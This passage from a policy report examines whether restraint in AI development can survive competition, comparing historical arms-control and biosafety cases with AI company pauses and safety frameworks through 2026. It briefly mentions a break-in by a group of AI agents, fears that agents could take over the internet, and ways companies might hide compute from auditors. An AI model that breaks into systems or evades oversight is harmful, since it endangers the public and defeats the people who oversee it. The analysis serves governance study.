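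The classification is likely to cause the most arguments. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and they acknowledge many edge cases. A company might label an experiment as safety work, or train a model on its conversations with customers, a use of computing power that they propose to report separately. A company could also be using chips that it describes as idle.

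A company might leave some of its chips out of the log. Small omissions matter more when the permitted share is low. Suppose a company hides capability research that uses 5% of its computing power. Under Gan's square-root formula, this speeds up progress by about 4% if the declared share is 64%, but by about 12% if the declared share is 19%. Stricter agreements would therefore require more precise auditing.

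Even an accurate account would miss improvements that need little computing power. If researchers found a much better algorithm, the company could advance faster while its published percentages stayed the same. Evaluators inside the company might notice this, and they could also look for chips missing from the log, so the two proposals would work better together.

Larsen and Dean published their scheme on 18 November 2026 as a proposal for companies to adopt, and said they were not very confident in any particular detail. The safety audits promised under the White House accord would not replace it, because the accord does not cover the speed of development. Companies could start logging and classifying jobs before they agreed on any limit. That would give auditors time to find errors while they still did little harm, and would let a later agreement take effect sooner.

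## Has restraint survived competition in other technologies?

In other technologies, restraint has lasted longest where rivals could see each other comply and gained little by cheating. It has usually ended when a powerful participant decided that restraint was putting it at a disadvantage. The five cases below concern nuclear tests, recombinant DNA, battleships, biological weapons and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. None closely matches AI, but each has features that the game-theoretic models leave out, such as participants withdrawing openly and competition shifting to whatever an agreement doesn't cover.

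### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In 1954 fallout from a 15-megaton American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death. The public grew more afraid of fallout, although the US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. The pressure for restraint therefore came more from the visible harm of testing than from the growing power of the weapons.

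In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to determine whether violations of a nuclear test ban could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed to carry out more tests that autumn. The American halt began on 31 October, and the Soviet Union joined after two more tests in November.

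The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted 34 months without a treaty. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. In *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), American intelligence agencies attributed the decision mainly to Soviet military leaders' desire for tests, most urgently for missile defence, and to the West's firmness over Berlin. The agencies thought Moscow had earlier expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. That was a reasonable expectation, because the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing President Kennedy to resume, as the *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the State Department's Office of the Historian records.

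The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union left openly, not through the secret cheating that American officials had worried about. The Soviet Union had prepared its test sites for many months while apparently still complying, and instruments that detect explosions would have given little warning of that.

Testing then far exceeded its earlier rate. The four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962 (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Gan's model of an AI pause has a similar surge when the pause ends.

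The moratorium also delayed some safety work. In 1959 scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory realised that four types of bomb already in service might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosives. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how the laboratory investigated this with 35 small underground experiments instead of full tests. The largest released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower approved the experiments, and his government decided that they did not count as weapon tests. The experiments made it possible to fix one important weapon, but a safe version of another had to wait until testing resumed. Thorn and Westervelt worked at Los Alamos and present this as a warning about test bans, so they were not neutral, but the case is still an example of some safety research needing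 the activity that was being restrained.

Talks on a permanent ban on nuclear tests kept failing over inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted about eight to ten inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three. That July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused to allow any. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from a distance, and they finished negotiating it in ten days.

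The Limited Test Ban Treaty is still in force, but it did little to constrain the weapons programmes. Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests. According to the United Nations, 75% of all nuclear test explosions during the Cold War took place underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Kimball and Boese conclude that it did not impede weapons development, and that it weakened public pressure for a full ban by removing the visible part of the arms race.

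Governments completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but thirty years later it had 179 ratifications and was still not in force (Kommersant, 2026). The largest nuclear powers have kept to a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s, though the Trump administration's approach has put it in doubt. The experts Losey (2025) consulted expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, and to use the chance to catch up. The United States, as the leader, therefore has a selfish reason to keep the moratorium. Compliance is still difficult to check. In 2026, American researchers set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled nuclear tests of the kind China allegedly conducts (Trevithick, 2026).

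### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

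No accident had happened, and nobody inspected laboratories. But the field was small, and a biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained little from a secret lead, because getting credit for the results meant publishing them.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and some work required bacteria too weak to survive outside it. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear.

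The moratorium lasted only seven months and ended before the technology had much commercial value. Genentech, which first used the technology to make human insulin, was founded in April 1976. *Science* reported in 1977 that a university team racing to clone an insulin gene had used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists had been able to speak freely at the time because most worked for public institutions, whereas many now worked for companies.

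### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was an attempt to avoid an expensive arms race, so it fits this report's definition of restraint less well than the other cases. Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France limited the total tonnage of their largest warships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75 (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*). The treaty had no verification clause, perhaps because a battleship under construction was hard to hide.

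The limits did not cover the number of smaller warships, and the navies competed in cruisers instead until a second treaty limited those too in 1930. Japan had long resented its ratio. It withdrew from the 1935 talks on renewing the treaties and let them expire the following year. Britain, France and the United States agreed on new limits, with a clause that raised the limits if Japan stayed out.

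Japan then built two battleships of more than 60,000 tons, against a treaty limit of 35,000, and kept their size secret. Its rivals could know that a ship was being built without knowing how powerful it would be. Something similar could happen with a large data centre.

The ratio fixed the existing balance of power, which made the treaty possible but also gave Japan a grievance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)*, a review of what AI researchers have taken from nuclear history, reports a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. An AI pause that freezes every developer at its current position would have the same problem, and the developer in second place would have the strongest reason to leave.

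### Biological weapons, from 1972

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It came into force in March 1975 and bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

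The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian drugs and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed that the United States had given up its own biological weapons. If their view was typical, the Soviet side never had the trust that restraint by both countries depended on.

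In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Western governments had already suspected the laboratory, but they did not learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, but the US State Department has since accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

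Detection took longer in this case than in the other four. The Soviet Union broke the treaty for 14 years before its rivals had a detailed account from inside the programme, and even an accident that killed dozens of people did not settle whether it was cheating. The United States still did not restart its own biological weapons programme. American leaders had concluded that they had little use for biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones, so suspecting that a rival was cheating gave them little reason to copy it.

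### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, for example by making a virus spread more easily so that scientists can study how a pandemic might start. In 2011 two research groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused this work for about a year.

A longer pause followed a series of accidents in the summer of 2014. US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. None of these accidents came from gain-of-function experiments, but they made people less confident that laboratories could contain a dangerous virus. OpenAI's halts in 2026 had a similar cause.

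On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. This affected 21 projects, and the NIH later allowed 10 of them to continue. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the government adopted a process for reviewing such projects before funding them.

The government could enforce the pause because it funded the research. Private laboratories and other countries were free to continue, and a researcher abroad could have published first. The new review process did not settle the argument either, and President Trump ordered another halt to funding in May 2025.

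### The cases compared

| Case | What prompted restraint | Who could see compliance | What a defector stood to gain | How long it lasted | What ended or secured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Fallout and public alarm | Rivals, except for small underground tests | Better warheads, missile defence, a show of strength | 34 months | Soviet military pressure and the Berlin crisis |
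| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Fallout and the Cuban missile crisis | Rivals, from a distance | Little, because underground tests were allowed | Still in force | Easy detection and a legal substitute |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Biologists' fears, without an accident | Other biologists, mainly through publications | Scientific priority | 7 months | Graded safety rules |
| Naval limits, 1922 | The cost of an arms race | Rivals, who could watch shipyards | A stronger fleet in the Pacific, for Japan | 14 years | Japan's withdrawal |
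| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Disapproval of the weapons and doubts about their use | Almost nobody | A secret arsenal that rivals had given up | Treaty still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start | American restraint held because the weapons seemed of little use |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Laboratory accidents | The funding agency | Publications, at the risk of losing funding | 38 months | A review process |

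### Which features go with lasting restraint?

Making compliance visible protects an agreement from secret cheating but not from open withdrawal. The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale where rivals could see least. But Japan ended the naval limits publicly, as the Soviet Union did the test moratorium, and better monitoring would not have stopped them. Simulated agreements that can fail only through undetected cheating will therefore last too long. The simulation should also include a chance that a participant openly withdraws, and that chance should rise when the participant falls behind or a political crisis begins.

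Small gains from cheating seem to matter even more. They explain why the 1963 treaty survived when the moratorium among the same three powers had not, and why the United States kept its side of the biological weapons ban. But the gains are often small because the agreement leaves a substitute, which can undo much of the restraint. Testing moved underground, and naval competition moved to cruisers. A cap on computing power for AI training might likewise push developers towards better algorithms.

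It is less clear how much the number of participants matters. Three countries were enough for the 1963 test ban treaty because they carried out most nuclear tests, and the treaty survived French atmospheric tests until 1974 and Chinese ones until 1980. But the biological weapons ban failed even though there were only two main rivals. Scharre and Lamberth find that fewer participants make agreements more feasible and can make up for complicated rules, as in the later nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union.

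The DNA researchers, who raised the alarm about their own work, agreed most strongly about the danger. This shared view also helped them end the moratorium in an orderly way, because they could agree on which precautions were enough. The gain-of-function pause also ended with new safety rules, though scientists still disagreed about the risk. These two cases come closest to a response rule with a condition for resuming. In both, the competitors were mostly academics who depended on public money.

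Scharre and Lamberth, drawing on a wider set of cases, conclude that an agreement's success has depended heavily on fear that an enemy will respond in kind and little on the agreement's legal status. They also find that simple bans last better than rules that allow a weapon for some uses. Treaties between the world wars, for example, required submarines to warn merchant ships before sinking them and to see the crew to safety. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the merchant crew. Germany initially followed such rules in both world wars but soon stopped. The 1963 treaty was also only a partial ban, but it was clear whether a test had taken place in the atmosphere, and complying with the treaty did not make the weapons useless.

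### Did restraint hold only where the technology was of little use?

The cases also fit a more pessimistic reading, in which governments give up only what they don't need. Scharre and Lamberth agree that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective, and they call military value the most important influence on whether states want arms control. They point out that nobody has managed to ban nuclear weapons worldwide, even though they cause far more suffering than chemical weapons.

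They give chemical weapons as the main exception. Gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and aim, yet most armies have not used gas for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union also limited missile defences and medium-range missiles, at least for a time, because both feared these systems would make war more likely.

Usefulness is also partly a matter of judgement. American leaders gave up biological weapons, while Soviet leaders, considering the same weapons, built an industry to make them. A weapon that helps one army may help neither if both use it, so fear of retaliation in kind can hold back even a useful technology.

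Even so, the five cases support the pessimistic reading fairly well. The naval limits are the best evidence against it, since battleships were central to naval power and the treaty held for 14 years. Recombinant DNA was also extremely valuable, but its moratorium covered only some experiments and lasted seven months. In none of the cases did rivals give up, for a long time and with no substitute, something that each believed would be decisive.

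### Technologies that nobody pursued

Looking only at treaties may understate restraint, because it leaves out technologies that people never developed or used much. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes this case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which lists valuable technologies that worries about safety or ethics seem to have slowed greatly, including nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

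Grace also argues that an AI that would destroy its makers has no economic value to them, so nobody has a reason to build it. This is correct for developers who are convinced of the danger. She recognises that others may be mistaken about the danger or expect to benefit before the harm arrives.

AI Impacts has examined three cases more closely. It looks for what it calls resisted technological temptations, which AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what was given up:

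- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by artificial means, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments.
- Countries that turned against nuclear power lose billions of dollars and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have saved trillions of dollars and at least 100,000 lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

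Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from these cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Social norms can strongly discourage a technology, especially when regulations back them up. Regulators get more blame for approvals that go wrong than credit for those that go well. Restrictions on use also slow development, because engineers learn by building. American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to construct, so fewer were built and the industry had fewer chances to find cheaper designs.

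Norms can also collapse quickly. Climate scientists avoided geoengineering research until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. A takeoff model in which a norm weakens gradually would not produce such a jump.

Korzekwa thinks the strongest objection is that nobody could have kept most of the value. Faster vaccine trials would have saved many lives without earning Pfizer much more money, and a country that cooled the planet would mostly have benefited other countries. So it may be that no single company or government was very tempted to go ahead. AI developers charge for their products, so their incentive to continue is much more direct. Grace has a similar doubt about one of her own examples, and says that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may not be useful.

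People may also have dropped some of these technologies for ordinary reasons. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or abandonment, many of which he says need much more study. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who saw petrol cars as more masculine. Poor batteries are at least as plausible an explanation. Counting such cases as moral restraint would make it look more common than it was.

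Maas replies that people also underestimate how often restraint has succeeded, because they forget the weapons that countries did not build and tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. Countries started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, for instance, and abandoned most of them. He nevertheless thinks that AI lacks much of what made restraint easier in the past. Many abandoned technologies needed long development with no profitable product along the way, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them.

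Kevin Kelly argues on his blog The Technium that prohibitions only postpone a technology, which will thrive in one place if people ban it in another. That would be a serious objection to trying to prevent advanced AI permanently, but it matters less for a takeoff forecast, because a two-year delay is large in a five-year forecast.

### How far do the cases apply to AI?

Five cases are too few to estimate how likely restraint is to fail, and they are not a random sample. Historians have written about them because something memorable happened. Other cases of restraint may have gone unrecorded, as Maas suggests, and some apparent successes may involve undiscovered cheating. If Pasechnik had stayed in the Soviet Union, the biological weapons ban might have looked like a success for several more years.

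AI also develops faster than these technologies did. After the Soviet Union resumed testing, the United States took almost eight months to begin atmospheric tests of its own. It could wait because American intelligence agencies thought it very unlikely that the new Soviet tests would lead to usable weapons within the next few months. In an AI pause of the kind Gan models, an eight-month delay could be too long.

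Commercial value is another difference. Battleships had no mass market, and the recombinant DNA moratorium ended before the industry began. AI also has far more civilian uses than most weapons, which makes it hard to say what a ban would cover. Scharre and Lamberth observe that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas" and compare it to pledging not to industrialise in the nineteenth century. Their paper is about military uses of AI, and a limit on training the most capable models would be easier to define than "no AI". But AI Impacts points out that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine.

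A rival could steal a trained model by copying a file, which is not possible with a battleship, and a pause by the model's developers would not restrain whoever had the copy. The original training is harder to hide because it takes large numbers of specialised chips. AI Impacts expects the experience of nuclear power to be more relevant if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. But the harm from AI may not grow in proportion to the number of systems, the way nuclear waste does with the number of plants. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would still not be good enough.

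## Has restraint by AI companies lasted under competition?

In 2022 Google and Anthropic chose not to release their chatbots to the public, but competition led both to reverse that decision. In 2026 fear of competition helped persuade Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Some similar episodes have other explanations. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full in 2019 after finding little sign of misuse, and no company began the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023. In September 2026 leaders of four major AI companies agreed that development should slow down, but by early December they had announced no common limit.

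| Episode | How restraint ended or changed | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full release after nine months | Little sign of misuse, and copies by other groups |
| Google's chatbots, 2022 | Public release 16 weeks after ChatGPT | Competition |
| Anthropic's Claude, 2022 | Release 15 weeks after ChatGPT | Competition, which also removed the reason for waiting |
| Open letter, 2023 | Nobody paused | No restraint to erode |
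| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, 2025 | Safeguards may depend on what rivals do | Doubt that rivals would match them |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | New promises that depend on rivals | Fear of competition, unclear tests and a lack of regulation |
| Calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | Some steps by single companies | Too early to judge |

### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

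In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in passable prose. It published a small version and withheld the full one, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

By then, withholding the model protected little. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That same month, two graduate students at Brown University published their own full-sized version, made with about $50,000 worth of computing power. But some other developers also held back. The Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face adopted staged releases, and a student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy decided not to after talking to OpenAI.

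OpenAI said it released the full GPT-2 model because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. If that was the reason, its restraint was consistent with a response rule, since it ended when the danger turned out smaller than feared. Copies of the model made by others probably also mattered, but GPT-2 was not a product, so OpenAI lost no customers by waiting.

OpenAI became more restrictive with its next model, GPT-3. From 2020 it sold access to the model through its own servers and did not publish the weights. It gave safety and revenue as reasons. OpenAI still keeps the weights of its strongest models private, and this form of restraint may have lasted because it is also good business.

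### Two chatbots that waited for ChatGPT

Google announced a capable chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021, more than a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Outsiders could try LaMDA only through a limited demonstration app. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, CNBC reported that Google's managers had told staff the company had to be more cautious than a start-up, because a chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation.

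Google held that position for a few more weeks. In January The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February and opened it to some American and British users on 21 March. Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready, and that the manager said senior colleagues had made the decision. Google called Bard an experiment and limited access at first, so it relaxed its caution but did not abandon it.

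This is the clearest case of erosion among the seven. There is little sign that chatbots became much safer in those 16 weeks, whereas ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in its first two months. But Google's earlier caution was only partly restraint, because a chatbot that answered questions directly could reduce the number of advertisements people saw, and it cost more to run than a search. A modeller who attributed the whole delay to safety would overestimate how much restraint competition had eroded.

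Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company explained that it had held Claude back because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude's general launch was on 14 March, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-4.

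By that account, Anthropic's views stayed the same, but its conduct changed because holding Claude back could help to prevent a race only while nobody else had started one. The episode still counts as erosion, since a rival's release ended the delay. It fits the trust game, in which a developer restrains itself only while it expects its rivals to do the same. It fits the prisoner's dilemma less well, because in that game Anthropic would have released Claude as soon as it could.

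### The six-month pause that nobody began

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and every key developer to take part, and it asked governments to impose a pause if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

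None of the leading companies paused. In April Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. An observer could therefore have mistaken the company's ordinary schedule for compliance. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

Amodei argued in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then were not capable of much deception or hacking, so slowing down to study those risks in them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for the head of a company that the letter had asked to stop. If he is right, a pause becomes more valuable as models become more capable, and developers who wait for alarming models before slowing down are not necessarily reckless.

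Competition may explain why no company volunteered to pause, but it did not end a pause, because none had begun. A forecaster who counted the letter as a failed pause would overestimate how quickly pauses collapse.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some of the safety frameworks that companies have published since 2023 contain exceptions for competition.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a section on what happens if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of danger. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and may lower its safeguards only if:

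- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements". The conditions follow directly after that line in OpenAI's announcement.

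The conditions do limit how far standards could fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival's rate 5, and both companies have this clause. OpenAI could drop to just above 5. The rival could not lower its own safeguards in response, because the clause requires a company to stay more protective than the one it is reacting to. But a third developer with no such clause could drop to 2, and the other two could then drop to just above 2. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once one dangerous model is available, a second may seem to add little risk.

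Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes OpenAI's later rewrite of the framework, announced in August 2026, to the break-in and to Astra's hacking ability. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. The update was late because OpenAI's models improved quickly, which is different from weakening the rules to match a rival.

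A disputed report about OpenAI's staff might be better evidence that restraint has eroded. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July. OpenAI says that the team remains.

Google DeepMind's exception is broader and has fewer conditions. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) says that the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company reasons that the precautions would protect society only if all the relevant developers took them. Google and other companies had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and critics asked whether a framework with this exception fulfilled that promise.

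Google DeepMind has since raised at least one of its standards despite competition. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the April 2026 version strengthened security for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The assessment rates the update an improvement overall but notes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little external accountability.

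### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

The promise had been weaker than it looked, because earlier versions of the policy contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strict safeguards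 that it might lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from more modest safeguards and will add to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

In the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the strictest promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

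| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
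| Competitors are close behind, and their safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Under this rule, the company's response depends on its rivals' positions as well as on capability. The promise to delay while in the lead resembles the strategy of Fudenberg and Koh's leader, who pauses until either safety work or its rival catches up. The promise to match careful competitors resembles restraint in a trust game. But the last row matches Amodei's view of the industry, in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is therefore most likely to be free of its promise when the race is closest.

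Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. The company added that governments had been slow to act and that it could not reach the highest levels of security without their help.

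Competition was therefore one of several causes, and it was mostly expected rather than actual. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". Weakening a promise in anticipation still counts as erosion, so a simulation should allow promises to weaken before any rival has abandoned restraint.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw the change as a broken promise, and that many now expected Anthropic to make some effort at safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and they blamed Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding. They also worried that other companies would use the change as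 an excuse to weaken their own policies.

They came to see the revision more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to admit this than to maintain a promise the company would not honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place, and it began publishing regular reports on its overall risk.

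Later in 2026, within nine months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public and postponed training its next model, although its new policy did not clearly require either. These actions fit neither the fears nor the old promise very well. A company's written rules and its conduct can evidently change in different directions, so a forecaster should not treat the text of a framework as the company's actual response rule.

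### From an employee statement to the September calls

By July 2026, people inside the companies were asking for a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned that automated research might advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control them. It also said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

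The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, so that everyone would know that everyone else saw the problem. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate rather than wait for the government.

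In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI might soon kill everyone. On 12 September Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, but not to stop training.

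Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that other AI company leaders responded over the next nine hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction but said the details needed working through.

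Some of those details were disputed. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He also promised to follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators.

### Washington, Beijing and the November models

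President Trump rejected a slowdown. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they waited for the government, people would know that the calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

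The Chinese government was no more welcoming. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused the companies' leaders of "fearmongering". Yet the two governments were open to some cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House took steps that same month to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The accord that six American companies signed with the White House on 29 September did not limit their pace.

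Companies kept introducing new models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in early November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Anthropic announced its pause in general releases only on 30 November, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The November launches are weak evidence that the September calls were empty. The companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September, and Amodei had not asked anyone to stop releasing models. But Anthropic gave up less by pausing when it did, because it had a new model on sale while it held back the next one. Models released in the first half of 2027 will be a better test.

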